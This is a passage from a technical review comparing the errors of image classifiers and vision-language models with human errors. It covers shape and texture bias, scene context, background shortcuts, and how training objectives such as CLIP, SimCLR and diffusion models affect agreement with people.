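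The choice of photographs is the study's main weakness. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues used the images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, adding some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Such images probably contain several strong clues, so a network can lose one and still be right. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. That task also requires finer distinctions, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole drop. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more than reducing texture did in 88% of the classes, which suggests that the selection affects the size of the losses more than their order. The selection also excludes most of the photographs that a network finds hard, which matter most for comparing its errors with people's.

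The scoring was stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted as correct only if the category's total probability was above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category as the network's answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, up from 28%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost as much as people. The ranking of the features stayed the same.

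### How much of each feature was removed

A larger loss of accuracy can mean that a network relies more on a feature, or just that the experiment removed more of it. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the fine detail in the images, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the edge structure. The two treatments were therefore not equal in strength, although the percentages measure different things and are not directly comparable.

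Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both on a common scale. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that does not come from a neural network, then found the combinations that best separated the 16 categories in the original photographs. Let J be the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage done by a treatment is

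damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which reduces texture, with a distortion that bends the image over a grid and so disrupts shape. Either one has a damage score of 0.5 if it halves J. At similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy from the blur. Burgert and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion.

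The reversal is not decisive, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments. Gaussian blur weakens edges as well as texture, and bending an image keeps neighbouring parts connected, whereas shuffling tiles separates them. The damage scale is also weak, because it uses up to 512 dimensions fitted to only 800 images, and the same images serve as the baseline for J. Some of the separation between categories is therefore probably accidental, and even a harmless change to the images could reduce it. It remains unclear whether texture or local shape matters more to these networks, and the answer may depend on how an experiment removes them.

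### Why shape bias and human-like errors can come apart

The formula for shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model whose answers match the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%.

A network's shape bias can therefore rise even when it hardly gets better at recognising shapes. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had first learned to tell how far an image had been rotated. They then trained the final layer of each on ImageNet labels. The rotation network's shape bias was 32.3%, ten points above the ordinary network's. It named the shape only slightly more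 often than the ordinary network, in 14.2% of images compared with 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from naming the texture less often, in 29.8% of images compared with 48.2%.

Shape bias also doesn't depend on which images an observer gets wrong. If a person and a network each recognise the shape in 80 of 100 images and never choose the texture, both have a shape bias of 100%. But if only four of each observer's 20 errors are on the same images, κ between them is 0.

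In practice, the two measures are somewhat related. Geirhos and colleagues compared four networks in 2020 and found that κ with people rose with shape bias, though even the network trained to favour shape stayed well below the κ between two people. Part of the rise occurs because a network that chooses the shape more often comes closer to human accuracy on these images, which raises the cap on κ. The same effect may contribute to the finding in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) that vision-language models make more human-like errors on these images than ImageNet-trained networks do.

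### The same labels with different training images

A training recipe includes the loss, the labels, the length of training, the step size and the augmentation. Augmentation means randomly changing the training images, such as by cropping them or altering their colours, while keeping their labels the same. Hermann and colleagues used augmentation to test how much of the preference for texture comes from the images a network sees.

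Convolutional networks can learn to classify images by shape. In one task, each image was a large letter built from small copies of another letter, and the label was either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in these architectures forces them to rely on the smaller pattern.

The way training images are cropped affects a classifier's shape bias. Standard ImageNet training uses a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Such a piece may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

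They then kept the random crops and added other changes one after another. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
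| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape bias more than tripled with the same labels, and here the network did recognise more shapes. It still named neither the shape nor the texture in 38% of the images, almost as often as the standard network (40%). Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell by 5.5 points, as one would expect if texture helps to predict ImageNet labels, for example by separating breeds of dog with similar outlines.

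Augmentation had a larger effect than the training objective. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But SimCLR uses strong augmentation, and a supervised network trained with the same augmentation reached 40.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, an operation that weights nearby positions according to their content, made little difference.

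A network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an ordinary ResNet-50, and it identified the shape in cue-conflict images with 66% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Accuracy was lower after the network averaged its activity over all positions, just before the final classification. Training seems to affect both which features a network extracts and which information it uses to classify.

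In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, modern training raised ResNet-50's remaining accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%, which suggests the same thing. The cause is unclear, however, because modern recipes change many things at once, including augmentation, regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) and the length of training. Some augmentations also remove pieces of the image, and a network used to incomplete objects may cope better with shuffled tiles without becoming more human-like. EfficientNet kept only 24%, so newer networks don't all share the improvement.

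The largest shift in shape bias came from imitating how human sight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with images that were blurred, nearly colourless and low in contrast, as a newborn might see them, then gradually improved the images to match the vision of a 25-year-old. The labels stayed the same, and all test images were sharp, unlike in studies that blur images only at test time.

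On a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest of three versions of the developmental training raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and the strongest raised shape bias to 90%. A large shift towards shape therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, at least with broad categories, though most of these figures are each based on a single trained network.

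Blur alone raised shape bias only to 41%, while the contrast treatment alone raised it to 73%. That treatment splits an image into wave patterns of different widths and deletes the weak ones. The remaining strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while many of the weak ones carry texture. The network also chose the shape less often when Lu and colleagues presented the same range of image quality in random order.

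Lu and colleagues also tested networks on images in which the arrangement of the whole scene forms a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the images, and the strongest developmental version in 36.2%. A network trained on images in the style of paintings reached only 14.3%, although such training produces a high shape bias on cue-conflict images. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without becoming much better at assembling a shape from parts spread across an image.

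## How people and classifiers use context

Shape and texture belong to the object itself, but a photograph also shows the object's surroundings. Researchers use "context" to mean three things. The first is the surrounding scene, such as a kitchen or a beach. The second is the object's relations to the things around it, such as its support, position and relative size. The third is what a person already knows, before seeing a particular picture, about what occurs where. A toaster floating above a kitchen counter suits the scene but lacks the usual support. A toaster on a bathroom shelf has normal support and size, but few people would expect it there.

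### How scenes help and mislead people

In 1975, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, then briefly showed them a single object. They identified objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf of bread, more accurately than objects that did not. They did worst when an unsuitable object resembled a suitable one, as a mailbox can resemble a loaf. In 1982, Irving Biederman and colleagues reported that people were slower and less accurate at detecting objects that floated, were the wrong size or did not belong in the scene. In a 2007 review, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba stressed that people take in a scene's general layout fast enough for it to guide object recognition.

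Part of this benefit may come from guessing. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that unsure participants tend to report whatever suits the scene, and in their experiments the advantage for objects that fit the scene disappeared once they controlled for such guessing. Whether context improves perception or only changes guesses matters less for error patterns than for theories of perception, because a guess based on the scene still produces a particular kind of wrong answer.

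Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured these effects on 2,259 photographs of objects from 55 categories. A box marked the target's position, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants typed one word for the object. The smallest targets spanned about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. For these, people were 4.7 times as accurate when they saw the whole photograph as when they saw only the contents of the box. For targets eight times as wide, the whole photograph raised accuracy by only about a tenth.

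Mildly blurring the surroundings made no difference, and neither did cutting the photograph into four pieces and rearranging the three without the target. Cutting it into 16 pieces lowered accuracy. A texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene did not help, so people apparently use the scene's meaning and rough layout. They also use it quickly, since seeing the scene for 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to improve recognition.

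Zhang and colleagues also cut objects out and pasted them into other photographs, either of a scene that suited the object or of one that did not. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When Pigs Fly*, later compared people with four networks on these images. CATNet, from the 2019 study, and CRTNet, from the later one, each process an enlarged view of the target and a view of the whole picture, then combine the two. Faster R-CNN is an object detector that also draws on the whole picture. DenseNet received only the target and a few pixels around it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for targets about two degrees wide:

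| Observer | Original scene | Another fitting scene | Unfitting scene | No scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| CRTNet | 78.4 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CATNet | 53.0 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.3 | 27.3 | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| DenseNet | 45.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 46.4 |

People and the two networks designed to use context were less accurate with an unfitting scene than with no scene. DenseNet's accuracy also fell by about seven points, although its input included almost none of the scene, so part of the drop probably comes from the pasted edges and the nearest pixels. The networks had an advantage in absolute accuracy because they chose from a fixed list, while people could type any word.

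People and CRTNet differed most when the object was pasted into a new scene of a suitable kind. People's accuracy fell 18 points compared with the original photograph, whereas CRTNet's rose three. For the largest targets, people did better with no scene (77.4%) than when the target was pasted into a suitable one (70.7%). Pasted objects often have unnatural edges or are the wrong size for their surroundings. These faults may have hindered people, but they hardly affected CRTNet, which benefited as long as the scene contained the usual kinds of things.

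### Breaking one rule at a time

Pasting an object into a picture can change the scene, the relative size and the edges at once. Bomatter and colleagues therefore made pictures in a simulated home, where they could change one relation without changing the others. They lifted an object 25 centimetres off its surface, put it somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom, for example), did both, or made it two to four times larger. The full set had 15,773 images of 36 kinds of household object, and 400 people took part in each experiment.

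Every violation lowered human accuracy compared with the normal scene, especially for small objects. People recognised small floating objects slightly less often than the same objects with no scene around them. Accuracy fell far below that level when an object was both floating and in an unlikely place. Enlarging an object without changing its surroundings also made people worse at naming it, which is the most surprising result because larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

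CRTNet showed the same broad pattern, though it was less accurate than people, particularly on small objects. It makes one prediction from the target alone and another from the target and scene together, then mixes them:

final prediction = p × (target alone) + (1 − p) × (target and scene)

The network uses p to estimate how reliable its prediction from the target alone is. A clear view of a mug should give a high p, so that an odd location has little influence. CRTNet learns all of this by minimising cross-entropy, as CATNet does, so any human-like behaviour in these networks came from their architecture and inputs, not from a new loss.

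To measure how closely networks resembled people, Bomatter and colleagues correlated each network's average accuracy with people's across 12 conditions (six kinds of context, each with two target sizes). CRTNet's correlation with people was 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.36 for CATNet. However, a version of CRTNet that answered from the target alone also reached 0.89. A network can evidently score well on this measure without using the scene as people do, perhaps because much of the variation comes from target size.

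The 2019 correlations have a similar weakness. YOLO3, another object detector, was only 13% to 26% accurate across the seven experiments, compared with 39% to 58% for people, yet its correlation with people was between 0.66 and 0.87. A network can do worse in the same conditions as people and still fail on entirely different images within each condition.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

Ordinary classifiers also use context, though their designers give them no separate way to process it. If most training photographs of cows show pasture, grass becomes a shortcut feature for the label "cow". In 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues described networks that recognised cows on grass but missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. Zhang and colleagues also mention that a picture of a cow in the ocean can fool recognition networks.

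Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this dependence by separating objects from backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and pasted each object onto the background of another image. Comparing backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from random classes controls for the damage done by pasting. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine classes and one on all of ImageNet:

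| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The mismatch in background alone lowered the first network's accuracy by 14 points and the second's by 6. The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal this difference. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain it. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only about two points, and adding more images of the same classes had almost no effect.

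Carefully chosen backgrounds misled the network far more often. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they could try many backgrounds for each object. Across a range of networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but mismatched backgrounds also misled them less, apparently because they had become better at using both object and background information.

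Training a network on objects with random backgrounds made it much less dependent on the background. Its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, although the loss function and the labels stayed the same. It became less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is often informative. Such a network would not necessarily be more human-like, because people use the scene when an object is small or unclear.

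Xiao and colleagues did not test people. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared people and a classifier more directly by giving VGG-16 the images from two earlier human experiments. The images showed each object in a fitting scene and an unfitting one, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. VGG-16's accuracy was 27 points lower in the unfitting scenes, while people's was 13 points lower in one experiment and 14 in the other. VGG-16 is an old network and there were only 40 pairs of scenes, but the result suggests that a classifier can be more sensitive to the scene than people are.

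### Knowledge and correlation

Classifiers can use context too, because the pixels they receive include the scene around an object. People's expectations also come partly from which things they have seen together. *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics...* reports that activity in scene-selective parts of the brain follows how often objects appear together in photographs. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, found similar associations in convolutional networks. The networks represented a bicycle and a helmet as more alike than a bicycle and a fork, even when each object stood alone on a white background.

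Using the scene can also be the right thing to do. If an object's appearance depends only on its class, and not on where it is, probability theory gives

P(class | appearance, scene) ∝ P(appearance | class) × P(class | scene)

Suppose dogs are 20 times as common as cows on beaches, and a cow is three times as likely as a dog to appear as a particular blurred brown shape. "Dog" is still the better answer for that shape, by 20 to 3, so calling a blurred cow a dog is an understandable error for a person or a classifier. If the animal is clear enough that its appearance favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1, "cow" is the better answer by 50 to 1. Answering "dog" because of the beach would then be a strange error.

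Knowledge about context is useful in this way only if observers can separate it from their knowledge of the object. Someone who knows that beaches rarely have cows can say so when looking at an empty beach, and can disregard it on seeing a cow there. Someone who knows that mugs need support will find a floating mug odd in any room, even one with unfamiliar furniture. Cross-entropy training on whole photographs does not require this separation. If cows and grass always appear together in the training photographs, a network can use the two as a single clue, which fails when one is missing.

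The difference is one of degree, because people also learn from examples. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) reports that people quickly learned which objects went with which surroundings in artificial environments where their existing knowledge was no help. They could then infer an object they could not see. Participants given labels answered faster, but people could learn the rules without them.

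### Adding human expectations to a detector

Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, collected this kind of separate knowledge and gave it to existing networks. Eleven people looked at 650 photographs that contained no cars or people. For each photograph, they used a slider to rate how likely a car was to appear there at some point, then drew a box to show where it would most likely be and how large it would appear. They did the same for a person. The participants agreed closely. The average ratings from one half of the group correlated with those from the other half at 0.94 for cars and 0.87 for people.

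Asking people to rate every new photograph would be impractical, so Katti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the ratings from a copy of each scene so blurred that its objects were unrecognisable. A second linear model then combined a network's confidence that a car was present with the car's predicted likelihood, position, size and proportions.

Suppose the combined rule answers "car" when the network's confidence plus half the expected likelihood exceeds 0.7. A faint car on a highway with a confidence of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.9 scores 0.85, so the rule accepts it. A box-shaped object in a bar with a confidence of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.05 scores 0.625, so the rule rejects it. The actual improvements came from both kinds of correction:

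| Network and target | Network alone | With predicted expectations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, cars | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| AlexNet, people | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 80.6% | 82.0% |

These results are for the kinds of scenes people had rated, and the gain across a wider collection of scenes was about one point. Expectations about cars and people also helped with other objects. For example, AlexNet's accuracy for bicycles rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, presumably because bicycles tend to appear where people do.

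Katti and colleagues conclude that people and networks represent context in qualitatively different ways. A control experiment gives this some support, since adding predictions from networks trained only on backgrounds improved accuracy by just 0.25 points on average. But many of the features that the linear model used to predict human ratings came from a network trained to classify scenes, so networks can evidently extract much of the relevant information, even if a detector's confidence score doesn't reflect it.

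The study measured accuracy but did not check whether the remaining errors resembled people's. The combined rule should make a detector more likely to miss a real car in an unlikely place. People might make the same mistake if they saw the scene only briefly, or they might recognise the car easily.

### Inferring the background before the object

A more recent method changes only how CLIP arrives at an answer. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PerceptionCLIP*, added a step in which CLIP first estimates attributes such as the background or orientation. It then compares the image with captions that mention both the class and the attribute. If z stands for the attribute, the result is

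P(class | image) = Σ_z P(class | image, z) × P(z | image)

For a photograph from Waterbirds, for example, CLIP might estimate that the background is water. It then compares the photograph with two captions, "a photo of a waterbird, on water" and "a photo of a landbird, on water". Both captions mention water, so the water in the picture should no longer favour "waterbird".

Using a detailed list of backgrounds with the largest version of CLIP raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds images from 44.6% to 61.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 87.7%. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the list. For a smaller version, a list with only "on land" and "on water" lowered worst-group accuracy from 26.8% to 16.1%, while a more detailed list raised it to 41.1%.

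On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy from 66.7% with a single caption template to 68.8%, slightly above the 68.3% that CLIP achieved with 80 handwritten templates. An and colleagues also altered ImageNet images in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down, and added a description of the change to the caption. A correct description improved accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points, a wrong one by 0.57 and a string of random characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain did not come from knowing the context. Human vision inspired the method, but An and colleagues evaluated its accuracy and did not test whether its errors resembled those of humans.

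### Unexpected objects in vision-language models

General-purpose vision-language models can also miss unexpected objects and report expected ones that are absent. For example, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show in *ORIC* that GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. They took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and changed only the object in each question. For a baseball field, a question about a bat became one about a vehicle in the background. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. Random guessing would score about 50.

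Li and colleagues attribute the drop to context because the photographs stayed the same, but the objects being asked about changed, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be harder to see than the bat. Their full benchmark of 2,000 questions has the same problem because it takes its unexpected objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. The best model on that benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. People checked a sample of the labels but did not answer the questions under the same conditions as the models.

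In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace objects in photographs, for example swapping an office laptop for a large piece of ham. Six models then named whatever was in the marked region. Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for replacements that suited the scene and 40% for those that didn't. The small difference between the two kinds of replacement suggests that much of the drop had causes other than poor fit. Covering the surroundings with noise, however, made the models better at naming unfitting objects, which is stronger evidence that the scene had distracted them. Merlo and colleagues also cite an experiment with ambiguous geometric figures in which the scene influenced models less than it influenced people, so models don't always rely on context too much.

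All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better. None of the context experiments shows that a model fails on the same images as people or gives the same wrong answers. Those that include people compare accuracy under different conditions. *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* compares people and models on objects in simulated rooms. People recognised objects better in an intact room than in a scrambled one, especially when something partly hid the object or the viewpoint was unusual. Conventional convolutional networks and vision transformers did not show this benefit. Models such as CLIP came closer to human accuracy, and their use of context was most human-like when they chose an answer by matching the image to text.

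This finding is compatible with the evidence that ordinary classifiers depend heavily on backgrounds. A network may have learned that certain backgrounds go with certain ImageNet classes and still be unable to use an unfamiliar room to work out what a half-hidden object is. CLIP's advantage may come from its captions, which often describe an object together with its surroundings, or from training on far more images than a typical ImageNet classifier.

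## Whether a different training objective makes errors more human-like

CLIP's training objective uses captions instead of class labels as targets. Other objectives use neither. Researchers had some reason to hope that training without either would make errors more human-like, because children learn to recognise objects without hearing the names of millions of examples. As with CLIP, however, the effect of the objective is hard to separate from those of data, architecture and input resolution.

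### Training without class labels

Self-supervised training takes its targets from the images themselves. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss falls as the embeddings of two copies of the same photograph become more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch. This is called contrastive learning. The trained network can't classify images yet, so researchers usually freeze it and train one final layer on ImageNet labels. *Position* (2026) points out that people still influence what such a network learns because they choose the alterations. For instance, matching recoloured copies teaches a network to give colour less weight.

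CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. In each training step, it takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes an embedding for every image and every caption. It then scores the similarity of each image to each caption, which gives a table of N × N scores with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss falls when each image scores highest with its own caption and each caption with its own image. If sᵢⱼ is the score for image i and caption j, the image half of the loss is

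L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

The caption half has the same form, with images and captions swapped.

For each image, CLIP's loss is softmax followed by cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch as the classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 1.386 with its own caption, 1.609 with a caption about a cat and 0 with one about a truck. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.916, the same as for an ordinary classifier with those scores. CLIP therefore differs from standard training much more in its targets than in its loss formula. A caption can mention the breed, the colour and the setting, and the wrong alternatives change with every batch. One text network computes all the caption embeddings, so two captions about dogs usually have similar embeddings, whereas an ordinary classifier learns a separate set of weights for each class.

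Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, a type of generative model that learns to produce images by removing noise. The network receives a photograph with random noise added, the amount of noise and a caption, and is trained to reconstruct the original. The loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned such models into classifiers without further training. They added noise to a test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each of the 16 categories, with captions such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category with the smallest average error. By Bayes' rule, if all categories are equally likely beforehand, the best answer is the category under which the image is most probable according to the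 model, and a small reconstruction error indicates a high probability.

### Errors shared by supervised and self-supervised networks

The first thorough comparison, *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020), had discouraging results. It tested eight self-supervised contrastive networks built on ResNet-50, including three versions of SimCLR, against 24 supervised classifiers. On cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes, a self-supervised network and a supervised one agreed about as well as two supervised networks did. Both kinds agreed much less with people, whose κ with each other averaged 0.32.

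The self-supervised networks also resembled the supervised ResNet-50 in their wrong answers. As uniform noise increased, ResNet-50 came to answer "knife" for almost everything, while SimCLR and two other self-supervised networks came to answer "clock". A network can therefore develop a bias towards one wrong answer without being trained on labels. People spread their errors fairly evenly over the categories.

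These self-supervised networks still had much in common with ordinary classifiers. They had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and their final layer was trained on the same labels. The contrastive loss may also be close to a supervised one. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that minimising it implicitly minimises a version that uses class labels. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one in 1,000 of the other photographs in a batch shows the same class as a given photograph, so pushing its representation away from all the others is almost the same as pushing it away from those of other classes. This could help explain the shared errors, though the result is about representations, not which images networks get wrong.

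*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compared the confusions of a contrastive and a supervised network with those of people on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are small but undistorted. In the early layers, the contrastive network's confusions were more like people's than the supervised network's were, but in the deeper layers the two networks were about equal. A classifier's answer depends on its last layers, so the similarity in early layers may not make its errors more human-like.

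### Fifty-two models in 2021

The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues covered a much wider range of objectives and training sets of about one million to one billion images. Besides the 24 ordinary classifiers and eight self-supervised networks, it included vision transformers, CLIP, networks trained to resist adversarial changes and several supervised networks trained on very large collections. The table shows some of the results over all 17 sets of altered images:

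| Model | Targets | Training images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 1.3 million | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, separate training run | Labels | 1.3 million | 0.178 |
| SimCLR | Altered copies | 1.3 million | 0.179 |
| InsDis | Altered copies | 1.3 million | 0.138 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | Labels | 1.3 million | 0.240 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 version | Labels | 14 million | 0.240 |
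| SWSL, ResNet-50 version | Hashtags and labels | 940 million | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student | Labels, partly machine-made | 300 million | 0.169 |
| CLIP | Captions | 400 million | 0.281 |

The two ordinary ResNet-50 networks differ by 0.03 despite having the same architecture, data and kind of objective. SimCLR scores the same as the lower of the two, so its result is no evidence that contrastive training made errors either more or less human-like. Some of the older self-supervised networks score even lower, but they are also less accurate.

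Geirhos and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of architecture, amount of data and objective on κ. More data had a clear positive effect (p < 0.001), and transformers had a smaller one (p = 0.02). The objective, supervised or self-supervised, had no significant main effect (p = 0.10), but it interacted with the amount of data (p = 0.006). That interaction must come from very few models, perhaps only CLIP, because all eight self-supervised networks were trained on ImageNet.

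More training data did not increase every model's agreement with people. The ResNet-50 version of SWSL was trained on 940 million images and agreed with people no more than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. Two vision transformers trained on 14 million images had a slightly lower κ than their counterparts trained on ImageNet alone. Noisy Student was more accurate than people (83% versus 72%) but had one of the lower κ values in the comparison.

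The benefit of more training data also depended on the test images. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, κ rose almost in step with accuracy, and networks trained on large collections did best. People were more accurate than most networks on these five sets, so improving a network also brought it closer to human accuracy, which by itself raises the maximum possible κ. On the other 12 sets, where the best models outperformed people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

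Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they find the same shortcuts in the same training data. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same images, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. On line drawings, the ordinary ResNet-50's κ was 0.68 with VGG-16 and only 0.10 with the second ResNet-50. But on silhouettes, the values were 0.71 and 0.67, so changing the training images does not always change the errors.

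Adversarial training gives the clearest sign in these data that the objective can matter by itself. Each training step finds the small change to an image that most increases the cross-entropy, then trains the network on the changed image with the original label. As the permitted change grew from zero to its largest size, κ rose from 0.178 to 0.240, with the architecture and photographs held constant. Accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, further below that of people, so a closer match in accuracy can't explain the rise. The networks did not become human-like in general; rotating an image by 90 degrees, for example, halved their accuracy.

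Models trained on web images may have already seen some of the benchmark's distortions, such as low contrast. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduced new distortions designed for such models and found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. Each participant saw different images, so the experiment can't provide a human ceiling for comparison.

### CLIP's captions and CLIP's data

CLIP had the highest κ of the 52 models, and Geirhos and colleagues investigated why. The amount of data seemed an unlikely reason, since Noisy Student had almost as much and did poorly, although its machine-made labels may have been worse than CLIP's captions. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels than the ImageNet networks, they used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then trained one ResNet-50 on its top answers and another on its full probabilities. Neither network was much more robust or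 human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The objective was not sufficient either, because a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did badly on most of the altered images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the objective and the architecture must work together, since the same objective produced good results with a transformer but poor ones with a convolutional network. To isolate the effect of the captions, they would have needed a transformer trained on CLIP's images with a different objective, which they did not have.

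Other researchers have separated the objective from the data more carefully, but they measured robustness, meaning accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the size of the training set, the captions and the contrastive loss separately and ruled out each as the main cause of CLIP's robustness, which it attributed to the kinds of images in the training set. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the question as open.

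*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison. It trains two vision transformers of the same design on the same 10 million images, one with CLIP's objective and one with DINO, a self-supervised method that doesn't use captions. With a final layer trained on labels, the networks were about equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and on a second set of ImageNet-style photographs (53.0% and 53.5%). CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7% and 54.1%).

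Their embeddings also differed. When Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that were similar in one network's embeddings but not in the other's, CLIP tended to group images by the kind of object or the text in them, and DINO by colour and style. This suggests that training on captions could make wrong answers more reasonable, since a network that groups images by meaning may be more likely to confuse a dog with a wolf than with a brown sofa. Networks with equal accuracy can still differ in this way, but nobody compared these two networks' errors with people's.

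### Imagen and the generative explanation

For a while, generative training looked like the most promising way to produce human-like errors. In 2023, Jaini and colleagues reported a κ of 0.31 for Imagen, the highest of any model until then. Its shape bias was 99%, and its accuracy on the altered images (71%) was close to people's. On cue-conflict images, the generative models' errors were more like people's than ordinary classifiers' errors were.

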